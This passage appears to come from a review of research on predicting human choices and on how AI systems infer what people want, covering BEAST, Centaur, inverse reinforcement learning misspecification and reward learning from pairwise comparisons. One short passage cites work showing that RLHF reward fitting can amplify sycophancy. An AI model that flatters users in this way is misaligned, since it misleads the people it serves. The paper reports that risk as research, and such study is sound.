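*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the winning hybrid, BEAST-GB, on two much larger data sets. BEAST-GB predicted choices more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data and than dozens of behavioural models. It also predicted well in experimental settings it had not been trained on, where it did better than direct empirical generalisation, which uses people's choices in one setting as the forecast for another. The behavioural theory improved predictions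 even where data were plentiful and where BEAST alone did badly.

Two other projects make BEAST easier to combine with machine learning. Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky's *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model* rewrites it as a function that a computer can fit by gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) uses language models to extract BEAST-inspired features from gambles described in words.

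All of these results concern the average choice of a group. The 2018 competition also had a separate contest to predict the choices of 30 particular people in five problems each. Competitors knew how each person had chosen in 25 other problems. None of the 12 entries beat the simple baseline of predicting that each person would choose like the average person. This is discouraging for modeling individuals, though it may partly reflect how little 25 gambling problems reveal about a person.

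### Thirteen thousand problems

Another way to improve machine learning is to collect far more data. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published a study of over 13,000 gambling problems, with choices by people recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They trained a series of neural networks on these choices, starting with networks constrained by existing theories and then removing the constraints step by step. The network without any constraints predicted best. In that network, the value of a payoff or the weight of a probability could depend on everything else in the choice, including the other gamble.

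The study raised hopes that machines could take over inventing theories. Peterson and colleagues were more cautious, and wrote that it would still take human ingenuity to turn such a network into an explanation of how people decide.

Later work showed that the network had partly learned about the platform. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, trained models on either the laboratory data from the 2015 competition or the online data, and tested them on both. These are the typical misses on test problems in percentage points, again calculated from the mean squared errors:

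| Model | Laboratory problems | Online problems |
|---|---|---|
| Network with final training on laboratory data | 7 | 17 |
| The same network with added noise | 12 | 12 |
| Network trained on online data | 14 | 11 |
| BEAST, fitted to laboratory data | 10 | 16 |

The laboratory network was first trained on choices generated by BEAST, because there were too few real choices to train it from scratch. Each network was much more accurate on the kind of data it was trained on. The difference was especially clear in problems where one gamble was obviously better than the other, because online participants' choices were closer to an even split.

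Thomas and colleagues suspected that some online participants were guessing. They applied the laboratory network to the online data, assuming that some people choose at random and the others make more errors. This explained more than half of the discrepancy. Researchers who use machine learning to extract a theory from the online choices could therefore mistake inattention for a feature of how people value gambles. Adding 13,000 more problems from the same source would not fix this, because those choices would include guesses too.

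### Centaur

Gambles are a small part of what psychologists study. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to predict behaviour in almost any experiment that can be described in words. They transcribed 160 experiments into plain text, including what each participant saw and chose on every trial. The collection, Psych-101, covers about 60,000 people and more than 10 million choices.

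They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, to predict the participants' answers. They left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones amounting to 0.15% of the total. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

For the main test, the researchers held back 10% of the participants in each experiment. Centaur read one of these participants' sessions up to a given choice and assigned a probability to each possible answer. The average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the real answer was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. These correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models, which included the generalized context model and a version of prospect theory, in all but one of the experiments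 where the researchers compared them.

Centaur was also tested on three experiments that differed from its training data. One replaced the spaceship story used in training with one about magic carpets, another offered three options where similar training experiments had offered two, and the third used logic questions from a law school admission test. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the original Llama in all three. It also beat the specialised models in the first two, but none was available for the logic questions.

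Centaur's uncertainty also explained some of the variation in how long people took to answer. When the researchers let it play whole experiments by itself, it explored unfamiliar options about as much as people do.

### Four experts again

Centaur has 70 billion parameters, so it is hard to learn from directly. Its developers instead used it to improve a simple model of how people choose between two products rated by four experts, which is the same problem the shopper faced.

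The researchers first gave the participants' choices to another language model, DeepSeek-R1, and asked for an explanation. One explanation it generated was that people choose the product with more good ratings and, if the count is tied, follow the most reliable expert. This strategy explained the choices better than tallying, take-the-best or the weighted-additive rule alone. The strategy's AIC, a score that goes up with poor fit and with extra parameters, was 181.7, while Centaur's was 72.5, so the choices still contained a pattern that the strategy missed.

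To find the pattern, the developers used scientific regret minimisation, a method that Mayank Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths published in 2020. Every model makes some errors, and researchers can't easily tell which are avoidable, because people are partly unpredictable. The method compares the simple model with a powerful predictor to find the answers that only the predictor gets right.

In this case, people chose a product that had fewer good ratings but the support of a more reliable expert, so they used that expert for more than breaking ties. The developers replaced the two-step strategy with a weighted average of tallying and take-the-best. The AIC fell to 71.7, practically the same as Centaur's, and a person can still understand the model.

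They concluded that people combine heuristics and don't use a weighted-additive rule. Their evidence counts against the form of the rule they tested, but less clearly against weighing in general. With four experts, take-the-best makes the same choices as weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, and tallying gives every expert a weight of 1. Averaging the two sets of weights gives 4.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 1, which is also a weighted-additive rule. A shopper who used it on the products described earlier would prefer A by 5.5 to 5. The developers also revised their model after looking at the choices it had to explain, so it still needs to be tested on new data.

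### What Centaur's predictions depend on

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur relies on regularities in people's answers without understanding the tasks. They took four experiments that it predicted especially well and changed the text it received. One version removed the instructions, another replaced them with an order to always answer "J", and a third removed everything except the participant's previous answers.

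Centaur did worse with all three changes, so it was using some of the information. It still beat the specialised models in all four experiments when it had no instructions or misleading ones, and in two of the four when it was given only the previous answers. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions.

The test with the misleading order is weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems, because Centaur is meant to predict a person's choices, and the rest of the text showed someone who did not answer "J" every time. A psychologist who read that transcript would also expect that person to keep ignoring the order. The result with only previous answers is more worrying, because a model that has seen neither the options nor the rewards can't be reproducing how the person used them. It may just have learned patterns such as repeating or alternating answers.

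Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this more widely, in 27 experiments, with new models that they trained on Psych-101. They removed information step by step and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. Without instructions, 84% remained. When they also replaced the details of what people saw and won with phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", the models did worse than guessing. With only the previous answers, the models did even worse. So models don't generally predict choices well from previous answers alone, although Liu and Ding and another group had found that they did in a few experiments.

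This is a good reply to the claim that such models use only habits in people's answers. But models trained on complete descriptions may also have done badly because the altered text was unfamiliar. A score below chance suggests the text misled them, so the test probably exaggerates how much they depend on the missing details.

Oh and Gobet also found that Centaur's size is mostly unnecessary for the experiments it trained on. Their models ranged from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, and one with 600 million matched their reproduction of Centaur on new participants when enough trainable parameters were added. They suggest using such models to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment, so that psychologists can see how much a theory could still improve.

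### Similar predictions from different processes

Centaur's developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object that this treats an as-if model, which need only match people's behaviour, as an account of how people think. Centaur was trained to reproduce people's answers, so its success at this is little evidence of how people arrive at them.

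In one experiment, people make two linked choices and learn from the rewards. Other language models, given a description of the task's structure but no special training on it, fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur in some comparisons. Models without the special training could also match Centaur's similarity to human brain activity. These results remove two reasons for thinking that Centaur works the same way as people, but they don't prove that it works differently.

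BEAST raises a similar question, because it describes a process but is known for predicting choices at the group level. Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, looked for signs of simple rules in individuals' choices, using the 2018 competition data among others. Seror listed eight rules, such as comparing the most likely payoffs, looking at the payoffs that contrast most, or avoiding the largest possible regret. One rule always picks the left option and another always picks the right, so at least one rule fits every choice. For each person, Seror then matched every choice to a rule that fit it, using the assignment that relied most heavily on a few rules.

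About 53% of the 686 people relied on a few rules more than BEAST predicts, and 62% did so more than prospect theory predicts. A model can thus forecast the average well and still miss patterns in many individuals' choices. But the effect was small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average concentration on a few rules was only 0.028 higher than picking left or right would give, and only 0.006 higher in the 2015 data. In another data set, a model in which people judge payoffs against a personal reference point explained nearly everyone's choices as well as the rules did. Seror's method shows which rules fit a person's choices, not whether the person used them.

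Oh and Gobet's 14 models performed similarly on experiments in their training data but differed much more on 18 new ones, where the larger models did clearly better. All 14 beat an ordinary language model with 14 billion parameters on the familiar experiments, but only three beat it on the new ones. Much of what the models learned from 10 million choices seems specific to the experiments they were trained on.

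## What goes wrong when AI treats people as noisy maximisers

A model that predicts choices well can still be wrong about what people want. This doesn't matter to a shop that only needs a sales forecast, but it does to an AI system that has to act for someone. Designers of such systems usually assume noisy rationality, meaning that people choose better options more often but make random errors. If a person decides by memory or a simple rule instead, the system will mistake some effects of that process for things she wants.

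### A small sample mistaken for a dislike of risk

A woman who wants as many points as possible chooses between a 10% chance of 32 points and 3 points for sure by recalling five past outcomes of the gamble. The gamble pays 3.2 points on average, but she takes it only 41% of the time. Under noisy rationality, an option chosen less than half the time must have the lower reward. A system that assumes a β of 1 will therefore infer that the gamble is worth about 2.6 points to her and attribute the missing 0.6 to a dislike of risk. A higher β brings the estimate closer to 3 but never above it, and more data only strengthens the mistaken inference. If the system then invests her money, it will turn down gambles that would get her more of what she wants.

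When she recalls five outcomes, a single win makes the gamble look better than the sure 3 points whenever the prize is above 15. She therefore takes a 10% chance of 1,000 points only 41% of the time, the same rate as for 32 points, and the system would have to conclude that 1,000 points are worth no more to her than 32. If she had time to recall ten outcomes, she would take the original gamble 65% of the time. The system would then infer that she values it at 3.6 points, which is more than it pays on average, and conclude that she enjoys risk.

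In an AI Alignment Forum post, Steinhardt and Evans describe similar mistakes in everyday behaviour. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a system that assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk rather than a drink.

They also simulated a woman called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. After six days of delay, a system that assumed noisy rationality assigned a very high probability to her caring less about finishing than about avoiding the work. When she finished on the last day, the system treated the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started. A second system, which allowed for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the present, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

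### Weights that nobody used

Simple rules cause a different problem, because a noisy-rationality model can perfectly fit the choices they produce. Suppose a renter compares flats on three yes-or-no cues, first whether the flat is near her work, then whether it has a balcony, then whether the street is quiet. She decides by the first cue on which the flats differ. This is take-the-best applied to a preference, with the cues in her own order.

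Three cues allow eight kinds of flat, which make 28 pairs. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce her choice in every pair, because 4 is more than 2 + 1, and 2 is more than 1. With a high β, a system that uses these weights will predict her choices almost without error. The weights also imply that a balcony and a quiet street together make up for three-quarters of the loss of a short commute, a trade-off she may never have made.

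Weights of 100, 10 and 1 fit her 28 choices just as well, so the system can't tell from those choices which weights are right. The difference matters when it faces a new kind of decision. Suppose her employer may move. One flat will be near her work either way, but it has no balcony and the street is noisy. The other has a balcony and a quiet street, but only a 60% chance of being near her work. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the first flat scores 4 and the second scores 0.6 × 4 + 2 + 1 = 5.4, so the system picks the second. With weights of 100, 10 and 1, the scores are 100 and 71, so it picks the first.

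Even the order in which she checks the cues may mislead. She may check the location first because a map shows it at a glance, yet care more about quiet. The example depends on her using a one-cue rule. In the experiments described earlier, few people did when they could see all the facts at once, but more did when each fact was costly to look up, which is closer to the position of someone with hundreds of listings to read.

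### Why more observation doesn't settle it

A more ambitious system might try to learn the woman's decision process and her wants together. But as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, behaviour alone can't separate the two. The woman who gambles 41% of the time could be any of these people:

| How she decides | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Recalls five outcomes and compares the averages | As many points as possible |
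| Tends to pick the option she prefers | To avoid long shots |
| Tends to pick the option she likes less | To take long shots |
| Gambles 41% of the time regardless | Anything at all |

If we fix one decision process in advance, new choices can count against it. For example, a dislike of long shots doesn't explain why a prize of 1,000 points attracts someone no more than a prize of 32. But a system that is free to revise both the process and the person's wants can always add another want, such as having no use for more than 32 points.

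*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a forum post, gives an even smaller example: an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses a second button instead. The agent may want to press the first button, and the switch makes it act against that preference. It may want to press the second, and the switch removes whatever was stopping it. Or the switch may change what it wants. The same three explanations fit a man who smokes until his partner comes home. He may want to smoke but feel inhibited by her, he may want to stop and find that her presence helps, or he may enjoy smoking only when he is alone.

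Some readers of the post objected that such a simple device doesn't want anything. One reply was that many human values behave similarly, shifting with influences that may or may not be relevant. The post adds that even full knowledge of someone's brain would help only if we also made extra assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that, without assumptions about how people decide, a system can't rule out wants under which its loss would be at least half of the worst possible, whatever it does. They don't think this makes inferring people's wants hopeless, because people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. In a study by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Most of us would call that an error and not a wish to pay prices that match one's number, but we couldn't tell that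 from the purchases alone.

People must therefore share assumptions about which wants are sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Copying people's judgements of rationality into an AI system would not be straightforward, because those judgements differ between cultures and can change with the order in which questions are asked.

### Errors that do little harm

A designer has to assume some process by which people decide, so it matters how wrong that assumption can be before the system also gets wrong what people want. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out mathematically for a system with unlimited observations. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from what someone does, usually over a series of steps. The weaker of the paper's two standards requires the inferred reward to recommend the same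 best course of action as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all courses of action in the same order.

Noisy rationality meets the weaker standard if the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often. It meets the stricter standard only if her choices follow the formula and the system is right about everything except possibly β.

Suppose three restaurants are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a man. With a β of 1, he picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. A system that assumes a β of 2 will infer rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, which preserve the order and the relative gaps. If he instead picks them 67%, 9% and 24% of the time, because the worst one is on his way home, the system will still identify his favourite but will rank the other two in the wrong order. For the woman who takes the better gamble 41% of the time, the system will get even the favourite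 wrong, because her best option is not her most frequent choice.

Skalse and Abate's claim that a wrong β is harmless assumes that the system has unlimited data and can rescale its rewards freely. The claim may not hold for a system with few observations or with rewards on a fixed scale, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the simulations mentioned earlier, in which assuming too high a β led to poor estimates of the reward.

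In a plain-language summary in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) describe noisy rationality as robust to at least moderate misspecification. Assuming that people always choose the best option is much riskier, because that model tolerates no misspecification by either standard.

### Small errors that grow

With any of the usual models, even a small error about how much a person discounts the future can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) showed this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all courses of action identically. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance between the true and the inferred reward can reach about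 0.5, at which point the two are nearly unrelated. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a nearly correct ranking.

Suppose a reward function gives 900 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. For someone with a discount factor of 0.9, who values the next step at 0.9 of the present one, the penalty counts as 900 on entry, so the visit has no net value. With a discount factor of 0.91, the penalty counts as 910 and the visit loses 10. If the reward and penalty were a thousand times larger, the visit would lose 10,000. A reward and penalty that cancel out under one discount factor, and so have no effect on behaviour, can therefore dominate the total reward under another that is almost the same.

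Few people have preferences like that. Skalse and Abate say that ruling out such reward functions might avoid the problem, as long as the true one is still allowed. Their result concerns what a system can guarantee, not how often an ordinary error would be this serious.

They also found that no guarantee holds if the observed choice probabilities are slightly wrong, because people with opposite preferences can behave almost identically. With a β of 1, a woman who values tea 0.01 more than coffee picks tea 50.25% of the time, and one with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. In this case, mistaking one preference for the other would leave either woman only slightly worse off.

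*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion, although it also began with a worst case. A woman sets a dial anywhere between 0 and 1 and behaves almost exactly as the system expects, except that when she wants a very low setting, she is strongly drawn to a tiny range around 0.9. She rarely lands in that range, so the model of her is nearly right. But if the system sees her choose 0.9, it will infer that she wants a high setting.

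Hong and colleagues proved that for any set of observations from choices on a continuous scale, someone could have a quirk of this kind that makes the inferred reward badly wrong. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to sit exactly where the system happened to look. Under a further condition, they found a limit on the error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour.

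The divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The value of c is higher when the likelihood of a person's choices changes more sharply around the best-fitting reward. Halving the mismatch between the model and the person halves the limit. Roughly, the condition rules out people who would become more likely to choose vanilla if chocolate became more rewarding. The woman who recalls five outcomes also fails it, because the limit requires her choices to keep responding to the reward, and she treats every prize above 15 alike.

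The condition seemed to hold for several common biases. In simulations where people underestimated the risk of slipping off course or cared too much about nearby rewards, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues then had ten people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which many players crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The inferred reward steadily improved as the assumed model moved closer to the players' real behaviour.

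This is encouraging, but the unknown reward in the game was a single number, the position of the landing pad. The researchers also improved their model by mixing in a copy of the players' own behaviour, whereas a designer with a wrong theory may not know which changes would improve their model.

Skalse and Abate object to Hong and colleagues' use of squared distance between rewards to measure error. By that measure, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 are far from 200, 100 and 0, although both express the same preferences. It also puts 0.02, 0.01 and 0 very close to 0, 0.01 and 0.02, which express opposite preferences. A small error by this measure is therefore reassuring only if the rewards themselves are not tiny.

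### Biased behaviour can reveal more

Systematic mistakes are a problem for a system that doesn't expect them, but a system that does can use them to learn what people prefer. *Human irrationality* illustrates this with simulated drivers who join a road behind slower traffic. A driver who plans far ahead merges the same way whether or not she likes speed, so a system can't learn that preference by watching her. Among drivers who plan only a short way ahead, one who likes speed starts to overtake by leaving the road, while one who doesn't care much about speed merges normally.

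The researchers gave each driver one of four possible reward functions and told the system how far ahead the driver planned. When a driver planned seven steps ahead, the system typically assigned a probability of 25% to the true reward function, no better than random guessing. It assigned 44% when the driver planned five steps ahead and 50% when the driver planned three.

Random error can help an observer infer preferences for a similar reason. If taking an umbrella is the better option, a perfectly rational walker always takes it, whether it is slightly or much better. Her choices therefore show which option she prefers, but not by how much. If she sometimes makes mistakes, and makes fewer when the difference is larger, how often she errs indicates how large the difference is. In a set of small simulated problems, nearly every type of bias tested could make behaviour more informative than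 perfect rationality, at least at some strength.

Not every shortcut helps a system learn what people value. If the system knew the woman recalled five outcomes, it could infer from her 41% only that she values the prize more than five times as much as the sure 3. It wouldn't wrongly conclude that she dislikes risk, but it couldn't tell exactly how much she values the prize.

In the same simulations, a system that wrongly assumed noisy rationality sometimes did worse than one that had observed nothing and kept its initial guess. In one case, a short-sighted person headed for a small reward nearby because she couldn't see the larger one further away, and the system inferred that she valued the two about equally. Approximate models of bias did much better. A system that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still beat one that assumed noisy rationality, and assuming the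 wrong form of short-sightedness sometimes helped too. All these results come from simulated people, whose true wants the researchers had chosen.

### Three answers in the wrong order

These results all predate 2025 and mostly concern people who act in an environment. Recent work has turned to pairwise comparisons, which companies use to train language models. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, starts from the fact that some differences between two answers are easy to see and others take effort to find. An answer may be fluent but subtly misleading, for example. In Xing's model,

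log odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (reward of A − reward of B).

The default covers influences such as the order of the answers. The rewards are what the annotator would assign after considering everything relevant. If attention is the same for every pair and there is no default, the model is ordinary noisy rationality, with attention acting as β. Problems arise when attention differs from pair to pair.

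Suppose three answers, A, B and C, are worth 2, 1 and 0. B and C have the same layout, so people easily see which is better, but A looks different and is hard to compare with either. This table applies Xing's example to one level of attention, with no defaults and equal numbers of comparisons for each pair:

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Choose the better answer | Bradley-Terry prediction |
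|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 48.3% |
| A or C | 2 | 0.05 | 52.5% | 56.6% |
| B or C | 1 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 58.3% |

The majority picks the better answer in every pair, but the fitted Bradley-Terry model gives B a reward of 0.33, A 0.27 and C 0, so it ranks B, the second-best answer, first. Training a language model on these rewards would push it towards B.

The reversal happens because, under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds of A over C must equal the log odds of A over B plus those of B over C. That sum is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, but the observed figure is 0.1. The fit spreads the missing 0.5 evenly over the three pairs, about 0.17 each, which lowers the log odds of A over B from 0.1 to −0.07. If annotators compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A would come first again. The ranking therefore depends partly on which comparisons a company collects.

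Skalse and Abate found that noisy rationality identifies the best option if people choose that option most often. Their result doesn't rule out the failure here, because it assumes that some reward function could have produced the behaviour under the system's model, and no three rewards can produce these log odds.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a similar example with four answers of two kinds. People's choices favour one kind on average, measured in log odds, but the fitted Bradley-Terry rewards favour the other. Both examples use numbers chosen to produce the reversal, so they show that it can happen but not how often it does.

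Collecting more votes doesn't remove the problem. An even split may mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better for a reason few people notice, and we can't tell which from the votes alone. Xing shows that different combinations of reward, attention and defaults can produce exactly the same choice probabilities, much as different combinations of wants and decision processes can produce the same behaviour in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

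Low attention is expensive even when a system knows how low it is. To say which of two answers is better and be wrong at most 5% of the time, it needs at least

3.24 / (attention × difference in reward)²

comparisons. For A and B, that is 324. If people could compare them as easily as B and C, the minimum would fall to about 13.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena

Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The data contained 57,477 comparisons of 64 models. Removing ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

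The test measures the share of the variation in the log odds that no set of rewards can reproduce, because the log odds don't sum to zero around a cycle of models. This share is 31% in the example with three answers and was 4.2% in the Chatbot Arena votes. Random voting error alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would produce a share as high as 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

This is reasonable evidence against a single reward scale for these votes, but the departure is small, and the evidence weakens when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). It also doesn't show that limited attention is the cause. The votes come from many people with many questions, and pooling voters can produce cycles even when each voter has a consistent ranking.

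Splitting the votes by topic gives mixed support to the attention account. The estimated excess was largest for coding questions, where answers are hard to check, though the data were too sparse for a firm conclusion. There was no excess for mathematics, where many answers are also hard to check.

A low share of cycles wouldn't prove that the inferred rewards are right either. If everyone slightly favours answers in a familiar format, the Bradley-Terry model can represent this as extra reward for those answers, and no cycle appears. The system would still mistake the format for part of what people value.

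### The case for keeping noisy rationality

The noisy-rationality model has one adjustable number and works on large problems. Hong and colleagues say it has been very successful in many applications, and the research they cite includes work on robots that move through crowds.

A weaker assumption about how people choose can also mean that a system can infer very little. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well. If a system assumes only that she will eventually do about as well as if she had known the best actions from the start, it can infer which action she prefers in each situation, but in general nothing about how she ranks the others. If it assumes noisy rationality, the inferred reward can differ from the true one only by a limited amount, which depends on how often she meets each situation. The paper acknowledges that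 this assumption ignores the limits of human minds, because a perfectly noisy-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action.

When a system has to learn what people want, a model's past success at predicting behaviour is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. A robot that avoids pedestrians only needs to predict where they will walk, so a wrong account of their reasons may do no harm. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A system that assumes she enjoys boring tasks, and so predicts she will keep doing them, is right 99% of the time but wrong about what she wants.

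But a more detailed model can also be wrong. Steinhardt and Evans point out that language models that treated text as a simple sequence of words long predicted it better than models built on grammatical structure, although linguists had good reasons to expect the opposite. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. According to *Human irrationality*, this worked only slightly better than assuming noisy rationality, which Shah and colleagues blamed on the brittleness of their deep learning model.

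Suppose a second woman also takes the 10% chance of 32 points 41% of the time, but she knows the odds and actually dislikes long shots. A system that assumes noisy rationality will infer her preferences correctly. One that assumes she recalls five outcomes will infer that she only wants points, and will buy her gambles she would rather avoid. A designer needs some evidence that a person is deciding from memory before replacing noisy rationality with a model of memory.

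## Ways to build human decision processes into AI

A designer who has evidence that people decide by memory or by a simple rule can use that evidence in several ways. The least drastic is to keep the noisy-rationality model but trust some choices less than others. The designer can also write a particular decision process into the human model, let the system learn the process from data, or collect evidence besides the choices, such as how long people took or what they looked at.

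### Trusting some choices less

Many systems use the same β, or level of reliability, for every kind of human feedback. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* describes a way to measure β with calibration tasks, in which researchers tell people what to aim for and watch how well they do it, so that β is the only unknown. In a test with seven people, participants found it harder to demonstrate a route on a grid than to compare two routes, because the controls were slippery. Fitting β to each kind of feedback, instead of using the common default of 1, improved what the system learned from demonstrations and did not worsen what it learned from comparisons.

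Designers who can't measure β should guess low, according to the same paper. A system that assumes too high a β will treat a single mistake as strong evidence of what the person wants.

Fitting β also helped with some simulated biases, such as short-sightedness, but not with optimism, where people overestimate the chance of good outcomes. Even where fitting β helped, a system that knew the exact bias often did much better.

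Horter and colleagues set β separately for every comparison. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that an annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D))),

where θ is the value of D at which β is 0.5, and k determines how sharply β falls around that point. The judge considers the answer the annotator chose and not just the question, so someone who resists a misleading question keeps her full influence.

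Suppose three annotators prefer an answer that commits a well-known fallacy and one prefers the correct answer. The judge gives the first three a D of 0.9 and the fourth a D of 0.1. With a θ of 0.5 and a k of 5, β is 0.12 for each of the first three and 0.88 for the fourth. The best-fitting rewards then put the correct answer ahead by 1.4, whereas a fixed β of 1 puts the wrong answer ahead by 1.1. Lowering β equally for all four annotators would increase the wrong answer's lead.

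Horter and colleagues tested the method on two collections of questions that provoke biases. They paired each correct answer with a typical biased one, and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. On the larger collection, a language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before training on these labels, 1.8% after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% after training with the variable β. With five biased labels for every correct one, the model trained with the variable β still answered correctly 53.5% of the time.

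These results depend heavily on the judge. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the variable β raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points. For the four kinds where the judge was close to guessing, the gain was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues also used some questions with known answers to set θ and k. No human annotators took part, and the researchers already knew the preferred answer to every question, so the experiment doesn't show that a judge can tell a biased preference from a genuine one.

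The method also works only if some choices deserve more trust than others. The woman who recalls five outcomes takes the better gamble 41% of the time, and all her choices come from the same process, so none deserves more trust than another. If a system with plenty of observations lowers β from 1 to 0.1 for all her choices, it will infer that the gamble is worth −0.6 points to her instead of 2.6, because a very unreliable chooser would have to dislike the gamble strongly to turn it down that often.

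### Writing the process into the model

If the designer has a good idea of how people decide, the human model can include it. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, do this for choices about which of two patients should get a kidney. Their model has two stages. A person first edits each feature of each patient, for example by ignoring it or by noting only whether it passes a threshold. She then combines the edited values:

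log odds of choosing patient A over B = sum over features of (edited value for A − edited value for B).

The second stage is again the Bradley-Terry model, with the sum of the edited values as the reward. The new part is a separate editing curve for each feature, which the system learns from the person's choices. One feature can also change how the person edits another.

The researchers fitted separate models to the choices of 15 people in one study and 40 in another. The patients differed in features such as dependents, alcohol use and the years of life they would gain. They also simulated five people who followed rules that participants in an earlier interview study had described. The models predicted this share of choices that the researchers had held back:

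| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated rule users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the two-stage model was practically no more accurate than logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight, but it described how someone chose in more detail. For one participant, a patient's first dependent counted for much more than the second, and years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents. Logistic regression showed which features mattered most to this participant but missed both patterns.

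Such details can matter for unusual patients. Suppose a woman gives the same credit for one dependent as for several, and most of the patients she has compared had none or one. Logistic regression may predict those choices well, but it has to give every dependent the same weight, so it will rank a patient with five dependents far above a patient with one. A two-stage model can fit a curve that levels off after the first dependent, if its data include enough patients with several. She could also look at the curve and say whether it is right.

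Cousins and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people understand the curves or recognise themselves in them. A curve may fit someone's choices without describing how she reached them. The model also assumes that her preferences between A and B and between B and C determine her preference between A and C, which rules out the cycles that simple rules can produce.

One of the simulated people shows a related limit. She gives one point to the patient who would gain more years of life, one to any patient with dependents, and one to any patient who has waited more than six years. She then adds random noise and picks the patient with more points. The two-stage model found the thresholds for dependents and waiting time, but it can't exactly reproduce her rule about years of life. If three patients would gain 5, 10 and 15 years, she gives the better one a one-point lead in every pair. A model that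 edits each patient separately can't do this, because if 10 years leads 5 by one point and 15 leads 10 by one point, 15 must lead 5 by two.

An older example deals with temptation. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, models a person as a fast, automatic system and a slower, deliberate one that has to pay a cost to overrule it. She picks the option with the highest

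deliberate reward − ψ × (automatic system's best reward − its reward from this option),

where ψ is the cost of self-control. Suppose her deliberate system gives a kale smoothie 1 and a doughnut −1, while her automatic system gives them 0 and 1. With a ψ of 3, the smoothie scores 1 − 3 = −2 and the doughnut −1, so she eats the doughnut. If she orders today for tomorrow, and tomorrow's rewards count for 0.9 in the deliberate system and 0.5 in the automatic one, the smoothie scores 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6 and the doughnut −0.9. She orders the smoothie.

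An AI that assumes a person is rational and has fixed preferences can't explain both choices, and Peysakhovich shows that it may recommend changes that make the person worse off. His method recovers the goals of simulated people with two decision systems. But it assumes that a person's true interests are the deliberate system's rewards, a value judgement that no behaviour can confirm.

### Inferring what someone failed to notice

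A driver who crosses a patch of ice may like taking risks or may not have paid attention to the ice. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who first chooses which objects to attend to and then plans as if the others weren't there. The probability that she attends to a particular set of objects is proportional to

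exp(value of the resulting plan − number of objects + attentional bias).

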